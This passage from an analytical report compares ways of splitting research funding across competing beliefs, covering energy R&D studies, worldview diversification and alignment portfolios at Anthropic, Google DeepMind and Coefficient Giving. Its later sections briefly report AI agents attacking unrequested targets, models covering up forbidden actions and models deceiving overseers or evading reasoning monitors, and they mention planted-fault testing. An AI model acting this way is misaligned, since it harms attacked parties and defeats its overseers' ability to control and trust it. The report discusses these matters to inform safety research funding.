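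Under the $125 tax, high funding for solar joined high funding for bioelectricity in the core. In the earlier study, only two of the 13 portfolios had high solar funding. That study had also ruled out low funding for nuclear, but four of the 16 portfolios listed for this tax in Baker's slides have it, while seven have medium nuclear funding and five have high.

The extra models may not explain all of these changes, because the analysts also changed the objective and how they sampled technology costs. The first study minimised the cost of reaching a fixed climate target, so cheaper technology could only reduce that cost. With a tax, cheaper technology also lowers emissions, and the second study's objective counts the climate damage this avoids.

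The extra beliefs cannot explain why high solar funding became core, because adding beliefs never enlarges the core (exact ties aside). The new objective, the tax or the new calculations must be responsible. For nuclear, any of these changes could have contributed.

Kanyako and colleagues traced the remaining disagreement about nuclear to differences in how the models estimate climate damage. Almost every weighting of the three expert teams leads to high nuclear funding with DICE and medium funding with FUND or PAGE. Expensive nuclear research is worth more if DICE is right, because the tax keeps warming below 2.5°C, and in that range extra warming does the most damage in DICE. FUND shows a net benefit from such modest warming, partly because crops grow better with more carbon dioxide and people need less heating. In PAGE, people can adapt to most of the economic effects until warming reaches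 about 3°C.

For biofuels and CCS, the disagreement comes mainly from the experts. The source of disagreement affects which further research would help. Another survey of nuclear engineers would do little to settle how much funding nuclear should get, but better evidence on the damage from moderate warming might.

### Whether the truth was on the list

Belief dominance protects a funder who doesn't know which belief on the list is right, but not if all of them are wrong in the same direction. For example, no weighting of the three teams' estimates can give very cheap solar power a higher probability than the most optimistic team gave it.

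Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts of this kind against actual 2019 costs. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the comparison covered nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two types of electrolyser for making hydrogen. The experts' ranges contained the actual cost much less often than ranges from simple models that extend past trends. Both methods generally underestimated progress.

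The main exception, which Kanyako and colleagues report from the same comparison, is that experts systematically underestimated progress in solar and overestimated it in nuclear. This matters for both portfolio studies because their elicitations date from the same period, and actual progress has already exceeded some of their forecasts.

Later forecasts have sometimes been no better. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* discusses a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. The forecasts pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024.

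Meng and colleagues do not conclude that trend models are always better than expert forecasts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that the comparison covered few technologies and at most ten years, and that some expert forecasts included the actual cost. *The structure of technological learning* also shows that equally defensible trend models can produce very different cost projections even when they assume the same rate of learning.

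A more basic limitation for research funders is that trend models forecast what a technology will cost, but not how much an extra $100 million of research would change that cost. Kanyako and colleagues know of no method other than expert elicitation that can forecast this effect for each technology.

The experts' forecasting errors are a good reason to widen their ranges, but they don't show which grants to increase. Solar's rapid progress could mean that further research will bring large gains, or that the easy improvements are over. An expert can also be wrong about a technology's future cost and still be right about how much difference research will make.

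### When putting the money in one place is better

Both portfolio studies model research as changing the odds of cheaper technology by 2030. They leave out the possibility that each investment makes the next one more productive.

Production often works this way. On an experience curve, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, write this as

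c ∝ z^(−α)

where c is the cost of one unit, z is the number of units produced so far, and α measures how fast costs fall. They cite a review in which most technologies became between 5% and 40% cheaper with each doubling.

Suppose two technologies cost the same, one unit of each has been built, and each gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of its total production. If a government buys three more units of each, both reach four units and their costs fall to 64% of the starting level. If it instead buys six units of one technology, that technology reaches seven units and its cost falls to 53%. Buying only one technology makes it cheaper than splitting the money would, but the government risks choosing one that stops improving.

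Way and colleagues studied this trade-off for a risk-averse investor who can invest in two technologies. Sometimes one is so much better that it should get all the money, and sometimes a balanced mix is best. Between these cases, there are two good portfolios, each mostly invested in a different technology, and splitting the money more evenly is worse than either. A small change in the assumptions can then change which of the two is best.

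An investor in their model who is not risk-averse puts everything into one technology. A funder who only wants to minimise the probability of catastrophe is in a similar position, so if alignment agendas had strongly increasing returns, pooling would tend to favour concentrating funding.

Minimizing the maximum regret could still lead to a split. Suppose only one of two agendas can work, depending on which of two worldviews is right, and spending a share s of the budget on that agenda removes 8s² points of risk. Putting everything into one agenda removes either 8 points or none, an average of 4 if the worldviews get equal weight. An even split removes 2 points under either worldview, half the expected benefit of backing one agenda, but its largest regret is 6 points instead of 8, so it is the minimax regret choice.

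Nobody has measured an experience curve for an alignment agenda. Some agendas might have one, since a research group can build tools and train people that make its later work easier. But the evidence for these curves comes mostly from manufacturing, and Way and colleagues note that the costs of many technologies do not fall this way. Their model also leaves out how progress in one technology can help another. A funder should ask whether an agenda's second grant is likely to achieve more than its first, instead of assuming that returns always diminish.

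### What carries over to alignment

Neither portfolio study reports that a government used its results, and the researchers describe both as proofs of concept. Baker and colleagues suggest that officials allocating money under a European Union innovation programme could use such a list to start a discussion. Governments do face the same kind of disagreement. According to Kanyako and colleagues, the US government estimated the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, by averaging the models DICE, FUND and PAGE, which is pooling with equal weights. The energy studies show how the methods behave on real data, but there is no evidence yet that the methods lead to better decisions than averaging does.

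Alignment funders could copy the way Kanyako and colleagues traced the dispute over nuclear research. If two worldviews lead to different grants for interpretability, an analyst could change one judgement at a time, such as how soon models will learn to deceive their overseers, and see which one changes the recommendation. Funders could then pay for research on that question. This would be useful even if nobody trusted the final ranking of portfolios.

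Estimates for alignment would be much harder to produce. Energy experts forecast measurable quantities, such as the price of a solar module, so Meng and colleagues could compare forecasts with results within ten years. Alignment researchers may be unable to test their estimates of the risk from superhuman systems until it is too late to use the results.

Asking experts narrower questions can help in forecasting energy costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then use the record of older technologies to convert the ratings into likely rates of cost reduction. For solar, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. Alignment researchers could also answer narrower questions,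 such as whether a tool will find a fault planted in a model. But analysts have no record of past superhuman systems that they could use to convert those answers into points of risk removed.

The energy analysts also had expert estimates of how research results would vary with spending. No published survey has collected such estimates for alignment. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues came closest, but its respondents rated their agreement with statements instead of estimating effects. Alignment has no equivalent of GCAM, which combined separate forecasts for five technologies into the cost of a whole portfolio. Without one, experts would have to judge how research agendas interact.

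The energy studies had no fixed budget, so supporting one technology did not require taking money from another. All of the research together also cost little compared with the trillions of dollars in possible savings. High bioelectricity funding may have been core partly because it cost only $17 million a year. An alignment funder with a fixed budget or a shortage of researchers has to give up one agenda to expand another, which makes it harder for any grant to be part of every surviving portfolio.

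Each energy analysis used one agreed measure of success. Alignment funders share such a measure if their only goal is to prevent the same catastrophe, but not if some also care about how soon AI's benefits arrive or who controls AI.

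## Worldview diversification

The energy analysts could score every portfolio in dollars. A large foundation often has no such measure, because its advisers disagree about both what is worth achieving and what will work. One foundation has responded with worldview diversification, in which the funder gives each plausible worldview a share of the budget and a grantmaker spends that share by the worldview's own standards. Unlike the earlier rules, which compare finished portfolios, this one has the funder divide the money first and accept whatever portfolio results.

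### How the practice began and what changed

The idea of worldview diversification comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defined it as putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the foundation found highly plausible.

Karnofsky's main example compares malaria prevention with campaigns to free hens from cages. By the estimates he used, a leading malaria charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns gained the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. If the two years count equally, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human year counts 10 to 100 times as much, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good per dollar. If hens do not matter, the campaigns do no good. Almost any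 view of how much hens matter puts one cause far ahead, so a funder who acts on a best guess will give the other nothing.

Karnofsky thought worldview diversification could be justified when several worldviews might each turn out to be the best guide on further reflection and returns diminish strongly if one of them gets all the money. He also took seriously the case for acting on a best guess, since a foundation that achieves nothing does not go bankrupt and so lacks an investor's reason to hedge. He advised against diversifying for anyone confident that one cause is far better, and for individuals giving as much as $100,000 a year.

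Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews, which favour global health, preventing catastrophes, scientific progress and animal welfare. Its justification for diversifying has also changed. Karnofsky's first argument in 2016 was based on expected value. His second, about what people would agree to if they did not know how rich they would be, assumed that their values could not be compared. On its current page, Coefficient Giving no longer uses the second argument. It now considers the claim that some worldviews cannot be compared the most compelling reason to diversify, but concedes that the claim is controversial.

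### Where to draw the lines

The choice of worldviews affects who gets money, and the philosopher Richard Chappell thinks the foundation chose the wrong categories. He was criticising an earlier list of three: the long-term future, the near term including animals, and the near term for humans only. He finds the last one hard to defend, because concern for the near term could just as well favour vast numbers of shrimp over poor people. In his view, the case for global health work actually rests on trust in common sense and in the lasting benefits of healthier lives. He would replace the three with reducing suffering, reliably building human capacity, and pursuing small chances of very large benefits.

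One critic replied that this would upend global health funding, since a funder who wanted to build capacity might prefer to fund education, or to help people better placed to contribute than the very poorest. Chappell answered that saving lives costs so much less in poor countries that the priorities might not change much.

Under his scheme, the choice depends largely on how far to trust speculative estimates and on how much people in better health contribute to the future. He regards these as mostly questions of fact. If he is right, the argument that the worldviews cannot be compared is weaker even for the causes it was meant to cover.

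### Values or facts

In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy asked whether to model worldviews as agents with different goals, who can trade and make agreements, or as beliefs about the world that a funder can assign probabilities to. Alignment funders need to ask the same question before they adopt worldview diversification. Easy, Middle and Hard are beliefs about the world, since at most one of them is right and the people who hold them all want to prevent the same catastrophe.

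The foundation's reasoning suggests that it did not intend the practice for such disputes. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the foundation, explains why it funded both AI safety and biosecurity within its long-term worldview. Her reason was that AI was probably the bigger problem, but the last dollar spent on it would probably achieve less than a dollar spent on biosecurity. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning, which does not guarantee either area a share of the funding.

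### Diminishing returns

Karnofsky's first argument relies on a rough guess that spending ten times as much on a cause such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would achieve only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good if spent according to the best worldview and 1 unit if spent according to any other. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview then achieves 10 units, while splitting it evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14.

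The argument works only if the worldviews are fairly close in value. With the same figures, backing only the best worldview does better than an even split once it is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would defeat the argument, and his own example of the hens involves a difference that large.

Cotra doubts that diminishing returns justify much diversification across worldviews. Someone who accepts the long-term worldview may think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Such a person would rather spend money on a tiny chance of helping the future, or save it for a better chance, than spend it on people alive today.

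The argument works better for alignment than for the causes it was designed for. The best portfolio removes 4.46 points of risk under Easy and 12.49 under Middle, less than three times as much. But pooling already accounts for diminishing returns, and it funds an agenda only while the money does more good there than elsewhere. The argument therefore supports funding several agendas, but not guaranteeing each worldview a share.

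### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Karnofsky's second argument treats worldviews as people whose values would still conflict however much they learned. He imagines them negotiating behind a "veil of ignorance", before anyone knows how much money each will have. They might agree that whoever ends up vastly richer must support the others' main causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's figures, this would halve what the rich person achieves by their own standards, but the others would gain far more, so everyone has reason to accept the rule in advance. Karnofsky concludes that a funder who is unsure which of these people to side with should act as if they had made this agreement.

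A funder can object that nobody ever made the agreement. Cotra raises the more practical difficulty that its terms depend on what the negotiators know. If they knew nothing about the world, the person who cares about the long-term future would give up money in worlds where extinction is very unlikely in return for more in dangerous ones, and someone who cares about animals would give up their share in a world without animals. To apply such an agreement, the funder has to decide whether today's world is more dangerous, or contains more animal suffering, than the negotiators would have expected. Cotra prefers to start from what the foundation's staff believed when they began around 2010, a choice her interviewer called arbitrary. She suggested letting such agreements decide where perhaps a quarter of the money goes.

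Open Philanthropy defended a related principle of "outlier opportunities", which is to take a rare chance to do enormous good under one worldview if the loss under another is modest. In its example, a dollar spent on hens is worth 5 years of improved human life, after counting hens for much less than humans, while a dollar spent on a leading global health charity buys 0.002 years. Then a treatment for a rare disease becomes available that offers 2 years per dollar. This is less than half as good as helping hens but a thousand times better than the usual ways of helping people, and the foundation felt strongly inclined to fund it.

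Neither idea works well for disagreements about facts. A grantmaker for animals who spends money well gets hens out of their cages, which is something that people who value animal welfare wanted. But if a grantmaker for Easy funds better training and Hard is right, nobody gets what they wanted, including the people who believed in Easy. Negotiators who all want to prevent the same catastrophe have no separate causes to protect, so they would choose whichever rule makes it least likely on the evidence. The outlier principle also loses its appeal, because 5 points are better than 2 on a common scale.

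### Values that cannot be compared

Coefficient Giving now relies most on the argument that its worldviews differ on what kind of thing matters, so there may be no neutral unit for comparing their results. Without such a unit, a funder cannot calculate an expected value. Coefficient Giving therefore divides its funding according to how credible it finds each worldview overall.

Open Philanthropy showed that the unit used to measure value can change where a funder's money goes. Suppose a funder gives a 10% probability to the view that a hen's life counts for 1% of a human's, and 90% to the view that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen's life is worth 0.1% of a human's on average, which is enough to send a great deal of money to hens. If the funder keeps the same probabilities but measures in hen lives, a human life is worth 100 hen lives on the first view and an astronomical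 number on the second. The average is then astronomical too, and the hens get nothing.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant defend splitting donations in proportion to one's confidence in each moral theory. Some philosophers think a universal scale for comparing moral theories is possible, but they are not persuaded. They accept that uncertainty about facts is different, because the possible outcomes normally share a scale.

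This difference matters in one of their cases, where a hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with even odds on which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills ten. Anyone who knew where the miners were would block that shaft, but a person who doesn't know should block neither, because guessing would kill 50 people on average. A rule that only allows options some worldview recommends would exclude blocking neither. Similarly, the best alignment portfolio for a funder split evenly between Easy and Hard was not the top choice under any worldview.

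This argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to alignment, because a percentage point of risk is the same under Easy, Middle and Hard, and changing the unit cannot reverse the ranking.

The two remaining exceptions are people who disagree about how much the future is worth as well as how to protect it, and people who distrust estimation itself. Open Philanthropy noted that testing someone's distrust of speculative estimates by assigning it a speculative probability begs the question. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe, so a funder who scores their normal-technology view in points has already rejected part of it. The funder could reasonably set aside some money for their proposals and judge them by other standards.

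### Keeping options open

A foundation that works in many causes hires specialists, learns the fields and helps them grow. Karnofsky pointed out that it can then expand quickly in one of those causes if it later decides that cause is the best. This is a reason to do some work in each cause, but not necessarily a lot. In his experience, one full-time specialist with part-time help from one to three colleagues was enough to get most of the benefit.

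Option value carries over fully to alignment, and may be greater there, because more information can settle some disputes about AI, whereas Coefficient Giving thinks it cannot settle disputes about values. Suppose a funder expects a 10% chance of learning that Hard is right before spending the main budget. If it has kept a small theory programme going, it could then adopt (0, 1, 3), which removes 6.20 points. Without the programme, it might find only enough researchers for one unit of theory, and (0, 3, 1) removes 4.73 points. The programme's option value is 10% of the difference, or about 0.15 points.

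The calculation holds only if the evidence arrives in time. If people who hold the Hard worldview are right that models will look safe until their abilities suddenly jump, the funder may have no later chance to expand theory research and would have to fund it beforehand.

### Benefits to the organisation

Karnofsky listed several practical benefits of variety. Lessons from one cause can improve work in another, staff stay motivated when one area stalls, and the foundation can advise donors with different priorities. If it takes ten very different long shots and none succeeds, that is also some evidence that it is choosing badly. He admitted that the foundation makes relatively few bets and reasons about them in similar ways, which limits what it can learn from the results.

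Cotra's account gives these practical reasons more weight. She told 80,000 Hours that the foundation was betting on a new kind of philanthropy, thoughtful and sensitive to scale, and did not want the whole bet to fail because it had chosen a single cause with slow feedback and unclear results. She also compared following a philosophical argument to riding a "train going to crazy town". The case for reducing extinction risk above all else is one stop, and later stops include the possibility that our world is a simulation. Cotra became uncomfortable with the later conclusions, which made her more sympathetic to colleagues who had stopped following the argument earlier. Her solution was to put only part of the money behind any one line of argument.

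Some of these benefits apply to alignment research more than others. A funder that supports several alignment agendas can attract researchers, and advise donors, who disagree with one another. Methods can also spread between agendas. But spreading grants within alignment does little for the foundation's track record, because all the agendas aim to prevent the same event, and if it never happens, nobody may be able to tell which grant deserves the credit. The warning about long chains of argument still applies, since the case for relying on present methods and the case that only theory can help both involve many uncertain steps.

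### Setting the shares

Open Philanthropy considered splitting its budget equally between worldviews, which it called "blunt and unprincipled" but useful as a starting point. It preferred to set shares partly by credence, the probability that one would endorse a worldview after long reflection, and to give extra money to a worldview with much more at stake. For example, a worldview with a credence of 20% may deserve more than a fifth of the budget if its opportunities are 1,000 times as good as those of a worldview with a credence of 80%.

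In the worked example, a funder with credences of 25%, 50% and 25% in Easy, Middle and Hard would give their grantmakers one, two and one units. Easy's grantmaker spends its unit on training, which removes 2 points under that worldview, whereas oversight would remove 1. Middle's grantmaker puts both units into oversight, which removes 8.49 points, because splitting them between oversight and another agenda would remove only 8. Hard's grantmaker spends its unit on theory. The resulting portfolio, (1, 2, 1), is the same one that pooling selects.

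Other shares can lead elsewhere, and the result may depend on whether the grantmakers know one another's plans.

| Shares for Easy, Middle, Hard | Plans known? | Portfolio | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | Either way | (1, 2, 1) | 3.41 | 12.49 | 4.41 |
| 2, 1, 1 | No | (1, 2, 1) | 3.41 | 12.49 | 4.41 |
| 2, 1, 1 | Yes | (2, 1, 1) | 3.83 | 10.83 | 4.00 |
| 1⅓ each | Yes | (1⅓, 1⅓, 1⅓) | 3.46 | 11.55 | 4.62 |

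If Easy's grantmaker has two units and knows nothing about the other grantmakers, it buys one unit of training and one of oversight. If it learns that Middle's grantmaker will pay for oversight anyway, it moves the oversight unit to training. This is sensible by Easy's standards but lowers the score under Middle by 1.66 points. Pooling with the same credences would give (1, 2, 1).

Equal shares imply surprisingly uneven probabilities. If the money is divisible, each agenda gets a third of it. An expected-value maximiser would choose that portfolio only if they assigned a probability of about 57% to Easy, 38% to Hard and 5% to Middle. Equal shares disadvantage Middle because they don't depend on how much the money can achieve according to each worldview. For the same reason, experts cannot gain a larger share by exaggerating their estimates, unless the funder adjusts the shares for what is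 at stake.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) replaces fixed shares with an imaginary parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision maker's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote. This belief makes even a small minority worth bargaining with, so the delegates have a reason to seek compromises. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk that a lottery picks something almost everyone opposes.

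Parliaments can make inconsistent choices, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge. Suppose Easy, Middle and Hard have equal numbers of delegates and vote on the example's portfolios two at a time, without bargaining. Easy and Hard outvote Middle to choose (2, 1, 1) over (1, 3, 0). Easy and Middle choose (1, 3, 0) over (0, 2, 2). Middle and Hard choose (0, 2, 2) over (2, 1, 1), so every portfolio loses to another. The delegates could avoid such problems by settling every decision they will ever face in one session, but nobody could do that.

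Newberry and Ord propose the parliament for moral uncertainty and describe expected utility as the largely unchallenged standard for uncertainty about facts. "Largely unchallenged" is too strong, because the cautious rules challenge that standard. Even so, a funder who uses a parliament to choose between theories of how AI works is applying it to a problem its designers thought already had a better answer.

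### Trading between worldviews

Fixed shares can leave every worldview worse off than it needs to be. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a foundation that gives each cause a fixed amount every year, whatever opportunities arise. Suppose the last $1 million for animals would prevent 1 unit of animal suffering this year, while an extra $1 million for global health would prevent 4 units of human suffering. Next year the numbers are reversed. Moving $1 million to global health this year and $1 million back to animals next year gains 3 units for each cause. The funder can tell that this is better without knowing how the two units compare.

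Trade between the grantmakers could capture such gains. Sempere considers this a patch, because the terms would depend on who bargains hardest. He would prefer that the foundation estimate the relative value of its causes directly, though he admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Alignment worldviews at least share a unit, so the remaining tasks are to estimate effects and judge how likely each worldview is to be right.

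Grantmakers can also waste money by working against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If the donor splits the money between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two cancel out. Both theories would prefer to spend it all on malaria nets. To find such bargains, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a representative who owns a share of the money and may trade. They then apply a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which for two representatives chooses the deal that maximises

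(gain to the first) × (gain to the second)

where each gain is measured from what the representative would get without a deal.

For an alignment version, suppose two grantmakers with different worldviews have one unit of money each, and returns are constant. Each has a favourite agenda that removes 4 points per unit if their own worldview is right and none if the other's is. A third agenda removes 3 points per unit under both. If the grantmakers act alone, each funds their favourite, and the portfolio removes 4 points under either worldview. If both fund the third agenda, it removes 6. They need a binding agreement, because if one broke the deal while the other kept it, the portfolio would remove 7 points under the deal-breaker's worldview and only 3 under the other's. Nash's solution is for both to fund the third agenda, which gives each a gain of 2 points over acting alone, and so a product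 of gains of 4.

The bargain depends on the starting shares. If the first worldview controls 1.5 units and the second 0.5, they would get 6 and 2 points without a deal. The first worldview would then gain nothing from funding only the third agenda. Nash's solution puts two thirds of a unit into the first worldview's favourite and the rest into the third agenda, which removes 6.67 points under the first worldview and 4 under the second.

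A funder who used belief dominance would not need the negotiation when the worldviews have equal shares. Two units of the third agenda are better than one unit of each favourite under both worldviews, so the funder would rule out the split portfolio. Worldview diversification without trade would fund the split portfolio, because it guarantees each worldview a share even when another portfolio is better under every worldview.

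The same thing can happen in the main example when the money is split among many small donors. Suppose four donors have one unit each, two believe in Easy and two in Hard, and none knows what the others are doing. They buy two units of training, none of oversight and two of theory. This portfolio, (2, 0, 2), is worse than (1, 1, 2) under all three worldviews. Here the donors would not need a bargain, because one of the Easy believers would switch to oversight on learning that the other was already funding training.

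Guaranteed shares have one advantage over belief dominance and minimax regret, which is that they limit the influence of a worldview few people hold. The pessimists who think training and oversight increase the risk could empty the core of the example, and under minimax regret they could take away all of training's funding, however few people believed them. With a 5% share, they would control only 5% of the money. A funder that wants this protection can start from shares and then look for a portfolio that improves on the result under every worldview.

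## How labs and funders spread alignment research in practice

The formal rules start from estimates of what each portfolio would achieve under each worldview. Labs and funders mostly lack such estimates, so they work from scenarios, lists of favoured topics or the separate judgements of several advisers. Each method still resembles one of the rules and favours some worldviews over others.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

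Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the company's "portfolio approach" and sets out three scenarios for how hard it could be to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, methods available in 2023, such as human feedback and Constitutional AI, are largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

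Anthropic wanted its research to produce both better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of telling how safe a system is. Their uses differ between scenarios:

| Scenario | Use of better techniques | Use of better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Show that those systems are safe |
| Intermediate | Possibly prevent a catastrophe | Make sure the remaining risk is low |
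| Pessimistic | Fail, which is a sign that the problem is insoluble | Convince other people of this |

Measurement comes closest to a core investment here because it is useful in every scenario. The essay doesn't say how much of the budget measurement should get.

The pessimistic scenario is worse than the Hard scenario in the worked example. It corresponds to level 10 on Martin's scale, where no alignment research removes risk directly, and research helps only if its results persuade companies and governments to stop. If the risk is 80% and stopping would remove all of it, a study that raises the chance of stopping by 2 percentage points removes 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 points of risk. That is comparable to what a unit of ordinary research removes in the example, but the estimate depends at least as much on politics as on the quality of the study.

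Anthropic aimed to achieve the most in scenarios of intermediate difficulty, because it expected safety research to make the biggest difference there. This "affectable worlds" argument uses expected-value reasoning. A funder using minimax regret would instead have considered how much the plan could lose in each scenario.

An Anthropic researcher answering readers' questions about the essay said that the staff's views averaged out to roughly equal weight on every level of difficulty, though individuals ranged from optimistic to very pessimistic. For the pessimistic scenarios, the first goal was to recognise that the world was in one. Anthropic had aimed its interpretability research at this problem, though the work might not succeed in time. It also tested models for dangerous behaviour and studied deliberately misaligned ones, partly on the theory that a model may try to deceive people before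 it can do so well.

Even so, the researcher said, Anthropic's work was in some ways focused more on the optimistic scenarios. Research on those might raise the chance of a good outcome from, say, 20% to 30%, which made it the most efficient use of extra effort. Simple methods also provide a baseline for harder ones, so the company could start with them and gradually give the pessimistic scenarios more attention.

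Tackling the easier problems first works if a lab gets some warning before it has to solve the harder ones. Anthropic's essay says the signs of a pessimistic scenario could be sudden and hard to spot. If they are, the company might still be working on the easier problems when it needs results on the harder ones.

### Frontier development in every portfolio

Some readers objected that the portfolio took for granted Anthropic's large investment in frontier models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic proposed to keep building them in all three scenarios. One critic argued that rapid scaling is fine if alignment is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible, and that a company unsure which is true can answer any objection by pointing to a different scenario. Another noted that if several companies estimate the difficulty with some error, those that err most toward optimism will go furthest.

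Anthropic gave two reasons for staying at the frontier: methods such as debate work only on large models, and the most serious problems may not appear until systems are close to human level. It acknowledged that research done for these reasons could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

In belief-dominance terms, the critics wanted a longer list of portfolios to compare. Suppose access to frontier models lets a lab remove 2 extra points of risk under Easy and Middle, but building them adds 5 points under Hard. A portfolio that includes frontier development is then better under two worldviews and worse under the third, which makes the investment borderline. A lab can't discover this if it compares only portfolios that include frontier development.

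The dispute was still going in October 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them. If the problems are well beyond those approaches, he thinks things look grim for everyone. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was defending the company against another critic, Nathan Calvin, by arguing that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by building AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

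One of Calvin's complaints was that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy had dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change leaves Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario more dependent on persuading others to stop too.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a September essay in which Amodei called for slower frontier development. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems were getting better at building their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons are closer to observations than to arguments about the distant future, which suggests that evidence can change at least one borderline investment decision.

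### A shift to quicker results

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the long-term bet the company described in 2023. The team had mainly aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into parts and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

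Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the rising value of near-term work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have made progress. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

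A team's move from long-term to near-term alignment research does not by itself show that the team expects superhuman AI soon. Suppose a full account of a model's mechanisms would remove 4 points of risk if it came in time. The team sees a 50% chance that such an account is achievable and, if it is, a 40% chance that it arrives before the systems that matter. The long-term programme is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points, so the team should keep it over a near-term project worth 0.5 points. A large enough drop in either probability would reverse that choice.

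Any of three changes would justify switching. The chance of finishing in time could fall from 40% to 20%, which cuts the programme's value to 0.4 points. The chance that a full account is achievable could fall from 50% to 25%, with the same result. Or the near-term project could become worth 1 point because models have started to misbehave in ways that only interpretability can explain. Lindsey's account fits the second and third changes best. A funder who copied the switch because they assumed it reflected short timelines could be acting on a belief the team doesn't hold.

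Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making AI go well, with experiments to check progress. Much of that checking uses proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models. The review *Balancing rigor and utility* objects that the team never explained how a researcher would notice when a proxy had stopped tracking the real goal, an objection that matters most to someone who believes in Hard.

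When two leading labs put less into fully explaining neural networks, another funder's grant for that research may achieve more because it no longer duplicates their work, or less if the labs cut back because the research had stalled. A philanthropist would want to ask the teams why they cut back before deciding whether to fund it.

### Coefficient Giving's choices

Coefficient Giving does not publish how much weight it gives different worldviews when making technical grants, but one call for proposals gives a fairly detailed view of its priorities. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), issued when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy, offered roughly $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The funder favoured eight of the 21 research areas listed and set a high standard for proposals in three.

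Most of the areas the call favoured involve attacking or stress-testing current systems, for example by planting a hidden fault in a model and testing whether standard safety training removes it. The call also favoured practical uses of interpretability over the search for better ways to describe a model's internals. It set a high bar for more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

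The last of these seems to conflict with the call's stated motives. Open Philanthropy wanted to keep near-human-level systems safe and to find methods that still work far beyond human level. It doubted that any existing technique would achieve the second goal, and thought the answer would require fundamental research. Yet it discouraged most applicants from proposing entirely new approaches to that problem. This may simply be because good moonshots are rare and hard to judge. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, so their expertise probably also affected how much weight each worldview received.

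The funder had studied its underlying beliefs for years. In 2019 it was setting up a team to investigate and document them, and Joe Carlsmith joined that team and later led it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of these beliefs: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." They help a funder decide whether to spend money on AI risk at all, but they help less in choosing between oversight research and theory, which requires estimates of what each would achieve.

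Staff seek outside opinions on individual areas. The research training programme MATS places trainees with the funder's technical team, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving* lists their likely tasks: assessing possible areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability, interviewing experts, and helping to write future calls for proposals. This process resembles informal pooling, with staff deciding how much each expert's opinion counts. Like the research-priorities survey, it can miss links between agendas.

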